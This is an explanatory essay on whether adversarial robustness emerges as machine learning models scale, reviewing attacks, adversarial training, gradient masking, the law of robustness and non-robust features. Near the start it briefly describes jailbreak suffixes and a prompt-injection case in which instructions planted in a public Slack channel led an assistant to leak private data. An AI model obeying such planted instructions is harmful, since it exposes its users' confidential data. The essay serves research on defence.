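# Does adversarial robustness emerge as machine learning systems become more general and capable?

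## The question and the terms it needs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has searched for or altered to make a machine learning model get it wrong, although the correct answer has not changed. The best-known cases are photographs. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a neural network can mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly after a change to the pixels too slight for a person to notice. Researchers have since found adversarial examples for speech recognisers, game-playing programs and language models. For example, adding a string of odd characters to the end of a request can make a language model answer a question it would otherwise have refused.

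Models have become far more accurate since 2013 and handle a far wider range of tasks. It matters whether the weakness fades as they improve, because language models now read web pages, files and messages from strangers, and act on what they read. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, gives the example of Slack AI, an assistant built into a workplace chat service. An attacker could extract confidential data from private channels by planting instructions in a public one.

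### How small changes add up

The simplest classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses this classifier to show why tiny changes to an input can matter. Digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. A sensible classifier should ignore changes of about that size.

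It does not if the changes all push the same way. Let the attacker move every input value by ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each value then adds ε times the absolute size of its weight, and the whole sum moves by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × m × n,

where n is the number of input values and m the mean absolute weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With m = 0.01 and ε = 1/255, the sum moves by about 5.9. If the sum is the log-odds that the picture shows a cat, a score of +3 (a probability of 95%) becomes −2.9 (a probability of 5%), and no pixel has changed by more than the smallest step the file format can record.

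Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because the changes mostly cancel. If every weight has magnitude 0.01 and each value independently moves up or down by 1/255 with equal probability, the sum typically moves by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less. The ratio is the square root of n, so it grows with the size of the image.

Goodfellow and colleagues checked this on handwritten digits. A linear classifier that confused 3s and 7s in 1.6% of cases did so in 99% after an attack with ε = 0.25, which visibly changes the digits but leaves them legible. Neural networks trained on digits with random noise of the same maximum size as the attack still misclassified 86% to 90% of attacked digits, about as many as a network trained without noise. Training on attacked digits reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

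They also claimed that deep networks fail because they too behave almost linearly, but this claim has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a direct test. A common type of network is made of many linear pieces, and if the claim were right, an image and its attacked version should lie on the same piece. They lay on different pieces, and the network was markedly less linear along the attacker's direction than along a random one. So the arithmetic explains how many small changes can add up to a large one, but it does not settle why a given deep network is vulnerable. A later explanation attributes the vulnerability to non-robust features, patterns that predict the label in ordinary data but that a small perturbation can reverse.

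### Attack and defence as one problem

For a deep network the attacker cannot read the best change off the weights and has to search for it. Training adjusts a network's parameters θ to lower a loss L, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. The attacker holds the parameters fixed and looks for the change δ that raises the loss most:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

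The symbol ‖δ‖∞ stands for the largest change to any single pixel, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest ‖δ‖∞ the test allows. For images, ε is commonly 4/255 or 8/255.

The usual search method is projected gradient descent, which starts at a random point within the budget. At each step, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels to find which direction of change in each pixel raises the loss. It then moves every pixel slightly in that direction and pulls back any that has left the permitted range. It repeats this perhaps 20 or 100 times. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step of size ε.

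Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

minimise over θ the average, across the data, of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ].

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is adversarial training, which at each step attacks the current network and then adjusts it to label the attacked images correctly. If the loss stays low for every permitted δ, no attack within the budget can succeed. In practice nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the search may miss a stronger attack. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that it reached similar losses each time, so they thought no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

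Adversarial training has two drawbacks. It is slow. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a training step against a ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. It also requires the defender to specify in advance what the attacker may do. For images, the defender can limit how much each pixel value may change. Text has no equivalent limit, and Zaremba and colleagues compare the result to a game of whack-a-mole, in which developers train against the attacks they know and attackers find new ones.

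### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that a model still gets right under attack within a stated budget. Attack success rate is the share of the model's initially correct answers that the attack turns into errors. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* that this measure excludes inputs the model already got wrong because errors on them may reflect a lack of capability rather than a lack of robustness.

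The choice of measure can change the result of a comparison between small and large models. Suppose a small model has 50% ordinary accuracy and loses a fifth of its correct answers to an attack, while a large one has 95% and loses half. The large model has higher robust accuracy (47.5% against 40%), but attacks on it also succeed more often (50% against 20%). Studies of language models often count an attack as successful only if the output meets a particular goal of the attacker's, such as answering 42 to every sum.

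Results also depend on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most query the model, or build the attack on another model and hope that it transfers. Mądry and colleagues' best network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, scored 87.3% on ordinary images and 45.8% under a 20-step white-box attack with ε = 8/255. It scored 64.2% against seven-step attacks built on a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when that copy had no adversarial training. An evaluation using only the last of these attacks would have suggested that attacks barely reduce the network's accuracy.

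A more misleading error is gradient masking. Most strong attacks follow the gradient, so a model whose gradients are useless to the attacker can score well even though small changes to an input would still fool it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences presented at one leading conference as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masking. Some contained operations with no usable derivative, and others added randomness or chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. The paper's attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. The paper also lists symptoms of masking. One-step attacks may beat many-step ones, or black-box attacks may beat white-box ones, although the attacker with more power should never do worse. An attack with no limit on the size of the change should always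 succeed, and if it doesn't, the attack is faulty.

These lessons are easy to forget. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) published a defence inspired by biological vision that uses no adversarial training. It combines predictions from several layers of a network that receives noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, it kept 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) averaged the gradients over many random draws and built their attack on a version of the defence with a simpler rule for combining the layers. Accuracy on 100 test images fell to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100.

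The attackers had also made a mistake. In their first version, each stage of the attack measured its budget from the previous stage's output, so the changes added up. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found perturbations of up to 160/255 where the limit was 8/255. The 11% and 14% figures come from the corrected attack. A published robust accuracy is therefore best read as an upper bound, because a stronger attack than those tried so far could lower it, and it is a valid bound only if the attack kept to its budget. A study that finds robustness rising with model size also has to rule out that its attack worked less well on the larger models.

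### Average cases and worst cases

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, noted that writers often use "robustness" and "adversarial robustness" interchangeably, and set out formulas to keep different properties apart. With f(x) for the model's answer and y for the correct one, and with the worst case taken image by image as benchmarks do, they are:

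- ordinary accuracy: the probability that f(x) = y;
- robustness to natural corruptions: the probability that f(c(x)) = y, averaged over corruptions c such as blur, snow or sensor noise, as often as each occurs;
- worst-case robustness: the probability that f(x + δ) = y for every δ within the budget.

Corruptions such as fog and blur don't depend on the model, whereas an attacker chooses δ to suit it. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites earlier proofs that a network can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to attack, as the linear example would suggest. Evidence that larger models cope better with fog and blur is therefore weak evidence that they cope better with attackers.

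Even the gains on fog and blur need careful interpretation. Hendrycks and Dietterich compared AlexNet, from 2012, with the later ResNet-50. Ordinary error fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, and average error on corrupted images fell to about 77% of AlexNet's. But the extra error caused by corruption hardly shrank, so the improvement on corrupted images came mostly from better accuracy on images in general.

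Fort argued in 2024 that good scores on fixed test sets hide a deep mismatch between machine and human vision, which only an active search will expose. The argument centres on the gap between average and worst cases. People recognise images using a function they cannot write down, and machine learning copies it from labelled examples. The copy is excellent by every ordinary test, and with scale it has improved on new images, under heavy noise and at assigning low confidence when appropriate. But because images have many thousands of dimensions, failures can be too rare for random sampling to find even though a deliberate search finds one near almost any image. In Fort's example, a network rates a picture 80% likely to be a tortoise and, after a faint change, 99.999% likely to be a tank.

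### Scale, capability and generality

Scale, capability and generality can vary separately, but the idea that robustness will "emerge" conflates them. Scale is the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the computation used for training. Capability is how well a system performs, and generality is the range of tasks and inputs it can handle. A Go program can be superhuman at Go and unable to do anything else, and attackers have beaten such programs. The language models of 2023 were general but worse than experts at most tasks.

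Most studies vary only scale, since it is the easiest to control. Howe and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. On one of their tasks, spotting spam, the smallest model scored 98% without an attack and the largest 99%, so capability at that task barely improved while size grew about 1,500-fold. This helps isolate the effect of size, but it doesn't show how robustness changes when a model understands its task much better or learns many other tasks.

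### Three claims to test

One claim is that scale alone brings robustness, so that a large enough model trained only for its ordinary task will stop being vulnerable. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, reported that the safety community had often assumed something similar, expecting the problem to be solved naturally as systems grew more capable and general. The hope is that a system at or above human level will have learned representations (internal encodings of its inputs) at least as good as a person's, and so will be no easier to fool. FAR.AI doubted this, chiefly because of its own attack on a superhuman Go program. Mądry and colleagues had found weak early evidence for the claim, in that larger networks with ordinary training held up better against one-step attacks. By 2025 Zaremba and colleagues judged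 that scaling up pretraining without adversarial training had brought "limited (if any)" improvement.

A second position is that scale will make systems robust when combined with existing defences, above all adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues held this view in 2017. Under adversarial training, their small networks ended up giving every image the same label, while wider ones improved steadily. They therefore expected more capacity to bring more robustness, and wrote that secure networks were "within reach". Howe and colleagues offer a cautious version for language models. In their experiments, attackers gained more than defenders when both doubled their computation, but the advantage shrank as models grew. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) adds a variant in which extra computation at the time of answering helps most when a model has already had adversarial training.

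The remaining claim is that robustness requires a new method. Bartoldson and colleagues, who scaled adversarial training further on CIFAR-10 than anyone before them, concluded that meaningful progress needs better algorithms and architectures. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reaches the conclusion stated in its title. Fort holds a similar view. He regards adversarial training as patching errors one at a time in a space with far too many of them, and thinks human vision does something different and better that machines could copy. Impatience with the existing methods is common even among those who work on them. Nicholas Carlini, one of the best-known attackers, said in 2024 that the field "wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere".

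Researchers can test whether scale alone is enough by subjecting undefended models of several sizes to an equally strong attack. They can test whether scale combined with adversarial training is enough by doing the same with adversarially trained models. No scaling study can show directly that a new method is necessary. That claim becomes more plausible if the other two fail, and it would be false if either were true.

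In early 2023, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* also gave subjective probabilities of 20% that adversarial robustness is solved before transformative AI, 45% that it is solved afterwards and 35% that it never is. Transformative AI here means roughly AI on which a large fraction of the world's output would depend. The 45% is based on the idea that money and automated research would go into the problem once so much depended on it, much as cryptographers, after decades of broken ciphers, arrived at ones that have held. The 35% reflects the possibility that progress in machine learning strengthens attackers as fast as defenders.

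In FAR.AI's essay, "solved" only requires that nobody can practically exploit the system to cause a catastrophe. A system that attackers could permanently trick out of an extra 10% in a trade would still pass. Image researchers usually ask for accuracy under attack that matches a person's, so a model could fail their test and pass FAR.AI's. The two camps also disagree about whether people have adversarial examples. Fort thinks no small change to an image would make a person mistake a cat for a rocket, even if an attacker could compute gradients through the brain. FAR.AI allows that humans may have adversarial examples that are just harder to find, in which case a perfectly human-like model would have them too.

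The essay called for measuring how robustness grows with scale and comparing it with how capability grows. The comparison is needed because if robustness grows more slowly than capability, the gap between what systems can do and what they can withstand widens even as robustness improves.

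## Arguments that general learners should become robust

People who hope that capable systems will be no easier to fool than humans usually argue from a claim about what any good learner must know about the world. Separate mathematical arguments link robustness to a model's size, regardless of which concepts the model has learned.

### Natural abstractions

A room contains about 10²⁷ molecules of air, but a few numbers, such as temperature and pressure, are enough to predict nearly all of the air's effects on other things in the room. A learner with limited memory would do well to keep those numbers and discard the other details. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, calls such summaries natural abstractions and expects very different learners to arrive at the same ones. In the comments under Rohin Shah's newsletter on AI alignment, Wentworth gave the example of trees, a recurring pattern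 on Earth that even aliens would notice if they paid attention. Wentworth thought a mind quite unlike ours could also recognise anger and sadness as patterns in human behaviour.

As an argument for robustness, the idea needs four premises:

1. Some summaries of the world help almost any learner to predict it.
2. A capable learner finds them.
3. Most human concepts are summaries of this kind.
4. A system that has these concepts changes its answer only when a different concept applies.

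If all four premises hold, capable systems will be robust to any change in the input that would not change a person's answer. The first three are close to Wentworth's view, which is about alignment. The fourth, which is the weakest, turns a claim about concepts into one about robustness.

A network could have the concept of a cat and still detect cats by a cue that an attacker can alter. Similarly, a mercury thermometer and an infrared one both measure temperature, but shiny foil around a hot pipe makes the infrared one read far too low. Wentworth makes a similar point about human values. An AI might learn the concept, but its designers would still have to make its behaviour depend on that concept rather than on a proxy that fails in unusual cases. Training on labelled photographs has the same problem because it rewards any proxy that matches the labels on those photographs.

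Wentworth also concedes that a system could in principle model people as collections of molecules without losing predictive power. So the second premise applies to learners that, like people, cannot compute everything.

### Broader training and human-looking failures

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (August 2019), Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, gave a reason to expect human-like features in practice. A system trained on a narrow set of inputs can use many features that help with little else and that people therefore ignore. Training on a much wider range of tasks should make those features less useful, leaving broadly the ones people use, such as objects, three-dimensional space, causes, agency and deception. Shah contrasted these with the odd concepts found in the late layers of image networks, such as a detector for "lemon tennis balls".

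Shah described much of this as intuition, and the prediction was that systems would become easier to interpret. The argument does not fully support a prediction about attacks, because broad training discourages a feature only if the feature misleads the system somewhere in the broader data. If a faint texture accompanied fur in every photograph ever taken, more photographs would only confirm that the texture is a good sign of fur, and an attacker could still add it to a picture of a car. Non-robust features are of this kind, and theorems about trade-offs between accuracy and robustness formalize this worry.

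Donald Hobson, commenting on Shah's newsletter, argued that if the world determines which concepts are useful, machines should also make mistakes that people find natural. Image networks had by then reached roughly human accuracy on ImageNet, a large benchmark of everyday photographs, so Hobson expected their remaining errors to resemble human ones. In a collection of unaltered photographs that networks get wrong, Hobson found only a weak resemblance. One network had mistaken a dark, shiny stone for a sea lion, which a person might do at a glance. Hobson thought adversarial examples looked entirely inhuman.

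Shah replied that the same networks were "very subhuman" at other image tasks. Shah thought their high-level concepts were simply bad, and that ImageNet was narrow enough for networks to score well with bad concepts. The simpler features in the same networks, such as detectors for edges, curves and colours, did make sense to people. Hobson answered that if the concepts were merely immature, small children should have similar ones. If children's concepts differ from the networks', and neither set is uniformly worse, then systems with the same level of ability can have different concepts. Hobson also argued more generally that concepts do not lie on a single line from worse to better, so a system could go from subhuman to superhuman without ever having human concepts.

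Richard Ngo, in the same discussion, accepted the argument for trees but not for betrayal, a concept that depends on how human minds work. Shah thought that any system dealing with people would need the concept of betrayal too. An attack on an image classifier usually targets a concept like "cat", but an attack that gets a chatbot to answer a forbidden request targets something like "harmful", which is much closer to betrayal than to trees. If Ngo is right, natural abstractions could therefore make image classifiers robust without doing the same for chatbots.

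Chris Olah, who led a team at OpenAI studying the insides of neural networks, had a similar expectation for models below about human level. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) reports it, with a warning that the account is Evan Hubinger's own interpretation. In this account, very simple models are easy to understand, but somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use muddled versions instead. As capacity grows further, the concepts become crisper, until at about human level they start to become crisp but alien. Olah's evidence was that InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, is easier to interpret than the older and less accurate AlexNet. Rohin Shah also expected alien concepts eventually, but in issue 80 of the *Alignment Newsletter*, about five months after the interview, he guessed that systems up to perhaps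 ten times as intelligent as people would still use concepts we can understand.

If this picture is right, any robustness that came from sharing human concepts might be temporary, because a system beyond the turning point might be more accurate than people and still disagree with them about which changes to an input matter. InceptionV1 was also easy to fool despite its crisper concepts. In the most famous adversarial example, Goodfellow and colleagues made it classify a panda as a gibbon by changing the image too slightly for people to see. This does not refute Olah's claim, which was about interpretability, but it shows that a network can become more interpretable without becoming robust. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a more recent and related idea, makes the claim about convergence easier to measure.

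### The argument from incompetence

Shah's reply to Hobson is a version of a broader argument that today's systems are easy to fool because they understand little of what they see. People understand a great deal and are hard to fool, so systems should become hard to fool too as they approach human understanding.

Human vision may have its own weaknesses, but people can still recognise images at a glance despite the faint pixel patterns that fool ordinary image networks. A recogniser at least that robust is therefore computationally possible, and any theorem about unavoidable vulnerability must be consistent with this.

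Training a machine to be competent may not make it as robust as people are, because brains differ from image networks in much besides competence. They learn from moving, three-dimensional scenes and see the same object many times from different angles. They also evolved among camouflaged predators and prey, which are attackers of a sort. If human robustness comes from any of these differences, a system could surpass people at ordinary tasks without becoming robust. Ignorance alone also does not seem to make a learner vulnerable to adversarial examples. A network trained on ImageNet can name more than a hundred breeds of dog, which no three-year-old can, but there is no sign that a faint pattern of pixels would make a three-year-old mistake a panda for a gibbon.

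The argument can also become circular. When a superhuman Go program loses to an attack, a defender of the argument can always say that the program never understood Go. But if losing to an attack proves a lack of understanding, the claim that understanding brings robustness is true by definition and can't be tested. Testing it requires a measure of understanding that doesn't depend on attacks, such as scores on ordinary tests or the range of tasks a system can handle. If the argument is right, attack success rates should fall as those measures rise.

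### The law of robustness

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) asked why neural networks have far more parameters than the roughly n needed to fit n data points. They proved that for a broad class of models and data, fitting the points smoothly takes about nd parameters, where d is the number of values in each input.

They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the smallest number for which

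|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the straight-line distance between them. A small L limits what an attacker can do. If a classifier outputs +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog and switches its answer at 0, the attacker has to move a picture with output +1 by at least 1/L.

The law applies under four main conditions:

- **The parameters are well behaved.** Nudging them changes the function only a little, and none is astronomically large. Otherwise a single parameter could store a whole dataset in its digits, and counting parameters would mean nothing. Bubeck and Sellke show that some such limit is necessary for networks with three layers.
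- **The inputs satisfy isoperimetry.** This means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. Formally, the probability that f(x) differs from its average by t or more is at most 2 exp(−dt²/2cL²), for a constant c. With d = 784, c = 1 and L = 1, a deviation of 0.5 has a probability below 10⁻⁴². With L = 10, the limit is about 0.75, which is hardly a restriction. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere satisfy the condition, as do Gaussian data. A mixture of such distributions may not satisfy it, but the law still holds for one if it has few enough components for the amount of data.
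- **The labels are noisy.** Even someone who knew the true rule could not predict them perfectly, and the variance that remains is σ² > 0. Without noise, a small and smooth model might fit everything.
- **The model fits the noise.** Its average squared error on the training data is σ² − τ for some τ > 0, which is better than the true rule itself would do.

Then, with high probability, every such model has

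L ≥ C × (τ/σ) × √(nd/p),

where p is the number of parameters and C stands for constants and logarithmic factors.

The proof counts functions. Take one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L and give the data random labels of +1 and −1. Because the function is nearly constant, it cannot equal +1 on a large share of inputs and −1 on another large share. At least one of the two values is rare, with a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²). If both labels are common in the data, many points have to land in the rare region, so the chance that the function fits all n points is at most about exp(−nd/L²). Now consider N candidate functions. The chance that any of them fits is at most

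N × exp(−nd/L²) = exp(log N − nd/L²).

A model with p parameters can represent infinitely many functions, but rounding each parameter to a fine grid leaves a finite number N, with log N roughly proportional to p. If p is much smaller than nd/L², the chance that any of these functions fits the data is therefore negligible, so a model that fits must have L of at least about √(nd/p).

MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, has n = 60,000 training images of d = 784 pixels. For a network with p = 1,000,000 parameters,

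√(60,000 × 784 / 1,000,000) = √47.04 ≈ 6.9,

up to the constants. An attacker might then need to move an input by only 1/6.9, or about 0.15, on a scale where training points are at least 1 apart. Halving the bound takes four times as many parameters, and bringing it down to 1 takes about 47 million. With only 60,000 parameters, the classical minimum for fitting the data, it is 28.

The law shows that size is necessary for a smooth fit, but not that it is sufficient, because training need not find the smooth solution. A network with 47 million parameters may be able to represent a smooth function that fits the digits, but it can also represent countless steep ones, and nothing in ordinary training specifically favors the smooth one.

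Even finding a smooth fit might not help with new images. To show that about nd parameters are enough, Bubeck and Sellke construct a smooth fit by hand. At each training point they place a bump that is as high as the point's label and falls to zero at a distance of 1. The training points are further apart than that, so the bumps do not interfere. The resulting function fits every label and is smooth everywhere, but it would almost certainly output 0 for a new point drawn from the same sphere, because that point would lie outside all the bumps.

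L also measures only the function's steepest slope anywhere in the input space. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small. So the steep places that the law guarantees in a small model need not be near the photographs people take, although adversarial examples show that they often are.

The law also doesn't apply to a model that stops training before it fits the noise, since that model doesn't meet the fourth condition. Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which stopping early helped. Language models may fall outside the law too, because they are often trained on most of their text only once and may never fit the noise in it. Where the law does apply, the bound depends on the ratio of data to parameters, n/p. If developers double the training set whenever they double the model, this ratio stays the same and the bound does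 not fall.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with real networks in a discussion they call "highly speculative". Images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, so for MNIST they replaced the number of pixels in the law with an effective dimension of 15 to 150. By this estimate, a robust MNIST model needs roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments with adversarial training, accuracy on attacked digits jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gave an estimate of 10 to 100 billion parameters, when the largest robustly trained networks had up to a billion. Bubeck and Sellke raised the "tantalizing possibility" that existing ImageNet models lacked robustness only because they were too small.

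That forecast depends heavily on the effective dimension, which it assumes is around 2,000, about a hundredth of the number of pixel values. The paper also cites an estimate of about 40. With 14 million images, an effective dimension of 40 would require only 560 million parameters, a size that robustly trained networks had already reached. Bubeck and Sellke give a reason why the relevant figure could be higher than such estimates, but the range is too wide to predict from the law how large a robust model must be.

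The bound also depends heavily on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops this assumption and allows any distribution of inputs within a bounded region. The bound then weakens to order √(n/p), which is 0.24 for the MNIST example, too low to rule out anything of interest. The paper also proves a bound of order n^(1/d) for any function that fits noisy data, regardless of its number of parameters. This is about 1.01 with d = 784, but 3.0 with d = 10. If real data have a low effective dimension and no helpful structure, some steepness may remain no matter how many parameters a model has.

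Bubeck and Sellke left open how smoothness and training error relate to accuracy under attack on new data, which is what robustness tests measure. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) supplies part of the connection by proving that a model that fits the noise has a higher loss under attack on new data than on its training data, provided that the attack is small enough relative to the model's smoothness. The paper's lower bound on the Lipschitz constant remains of order n^(1/d) for the class of all functions of a given smoothness, but depends on the size of the attack when the class is restricted to functions with low loss. Neither result implies that a larger model will be robust on new inputs.

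The law therefore gives little support to the claim that scale alone brings robustness. It fits better with the view that scale helps when combined with adversarial training, which pushes a network toward a smooth solution. On that view, the law explains why a small network might fail no matter how well it is trained.

### In-context learning

Language models can learn a task from a few solved examples in the prompt, with no change to their parameters, an ability called in-context learning. *Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) studies the robustness of this ability in a simplified setting. Each task is a hidden list of d weights. The prompt contains N inputs with their noisy weighted sums, and the model has to predict the sum for a new input. The model is a single layer of linear attention, without most of the components of a real language model. The attacker can shift the distribution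 of tasks by up to a distance ρ.

The theorem bounds the error in the worst case:

worst-case error ≤ ordinary error + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + a term of order 1/N.

Here m is the width of each attention head, which the authors use to measure capacity. The first penalty shrinks as m grows. They conclude that the largest shift a model can safely withstand grows as √m, so a head four times as wide tolerates twice the shift.

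That conclusion holds only while the first penalty dominates. The second penalty does not depend on m, so however large the model, the guaranteed safe shift cannot exceed √(δ√N/C₂), where δ is the acceptable increase in error. With the paper's value of C₂ = 1/2, N = 16 examples and δ = 0.5, this limit is 2.

The source of the factor √(d/m) is a deeper problem. The paper first shows that the trained model performs ridge regression, a standard statistical method whose formula does not contain m, so two models of different widths would make identical predictions and be equally robust. The dependence on m enters later in the proof, through what the paper calls "scaling assumptions". The authors checked their derivations with the proof assistant Lean, but the link between capacity and robustness is still closer to an assumption than a result. The theorem also gives only an upper bound on error,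 so it does not show that small models do worse. Its attacker changes the mix of tasks, whereas adversarial examples come from altering a particular input.

The authors also tested 21 language models with between 0.1 and 7 billion parameters. They flipped the labels on a share of the examples in the prompt and recorded the largest share at which accuracy stayed above 70%. For four sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, the results were:

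| Parameters | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 3 billion | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 7 billion | 0.57 | 0.47 |

Tolerance rises up to 3 billion parameters and then falls. The paper attributes the fall to depth, since the 3-billion-parameter model has 36 layers and the 7-billion-parameter model has 28. But in another model family, Cerebras-GPT, a 24-layer model did worse than a 12-layer model with the same head width.

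Across all 21 models, tolerance correlated strongly with accuracy on clean prompts (r = 0.90). This suggests that capability brings robustness, but part of the correlation comes from the measure itself, because a model that scores below 70% on clean prompts fails before any labels are flipped. The highest scores are also hard to interpret. A model that still answers correctly when 60% of the labels are wrong must be relying on its prior knowledge of the task rather than on the examples, which may be useful in practice but is not robust learning from the prompt. The experiment also varied only how many labels were wrong and did not search for the most damaging prompt.

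## Arguments that vulnerability should persist

Ordinary training rewards an image classifier only for correctly labeling images like those in its training set. If an attacker can easily reverse some of the patterns that help it do this, a better learner may become better at using those patterns.

### Non-robust features

Ears and a tail are good evidence of a dog, but so may be a faint texture that no person notices. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that image datasets contain many such patterns and that networks become vulnerable by learning them. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1:

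- f is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, so that f tends to have the same sign as the label;
- f is robust if this average stays above zero when an attacker chooses, for each image, the permitted change that lowers y × f(x) most;
- f is non-robust if it is useful but the attacker can push the average below zero.

Their main experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify images. They picked a random class for each training photograph in CIFAR-10 and perturbed it until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then labelled each photograph with its new class, so a picture that still looked like a dog to any person might be labelled "cat". The perturbations were almost the only connection between the pictures and their labels. Yet a new network trained from scratch on these pictures correctly classified 63.3% of unaltered test photographs, compared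 with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original data.

Some of that accuracy could come from traces of visible cat features that the attack had added. Gabriel Goh found that this leakage could produce a small amount of accuracy. A second version of the experiment guards against it by giving every class one fixed substitute label, so that all dogs, for example, are labeled "cat". A network that relied on visible features would then learn to call dog-shaped things cats and would fail on ordinary dogs. The new network still scored 43.7%. On a simplified version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, the network scored 87.9% in the first version of the experiment and 64.4% in the second.

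"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" also reports an experiment that removed the non-robust features from the training data. The experiment replaced each photograph with an unrelated picture, whose pixels were adjusted until an adversarially trained network encoded it in nearly the same way as the photograph. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way had good accuracy both with and without an attack. When the pictures were built with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as on the training method.

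Training only for accuracy does not favor robust features over non-robust ones that predict the label equally well, and more parameters may help a model find the non-robust ones. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that vulnerability will remain an issue unless training explicitly discourages models from using non-robust features, as adversarial training does.

Learning the same features does not make different networks robust. The team trained five types of network on the relabelled pictures, and attacks built on the original network succeeded most often against the types that learned most from those pictures. These networks had converged on patterns that an attacker can reverse.

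Non-robust features do not explain every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer between networks, and a new network cannot learn to classify well from them. If Shah is right about broader training, some non-robust features may also stop being useful as datasets become broader.

The features may also be less alien than they seem. The philosophy paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) cites an experiment in which people guessed how a machine would label adversarial images and did well above chance on most of them. The paper suggests that people may miss the rest because human eyesight is too coarse, or because we cannot take in patterns spread across a whole image. On this view, the features are real evidence, but people happen to be unable to use it.

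### The accuracy–robustness trade-off

If some useful features are non-robust, a classifier that gives them up may lose accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove that this loss is sometimes unavoidable. They use an artificial dataset in which the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability and each input has two kinds of feature:

- one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise;
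- d weak features, which vary independently around a mean of ηy with a variance of 1.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and a classifier that follows the sign of the average is right 99.87% of the time.

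An attacker can shift every weak feature by 0.06 against the label, a small change compared with each feature's standard deviation of 1. The average of the weak features then has a mean of −0.03y, and the accuracy of a classifier that relies on this average falls to 0.13%. A shift of 0.06 cannot turn the strong feature from +1 to −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature keeps its accuracy of 95%.

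No classifier can have both advantages. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's ordinary error rate is at most e, and the attacker may shift each feature by 2η or more, then

robust accuracy ≤ e × p/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can therefore have at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% ordinary accuracy can have at most 76%.

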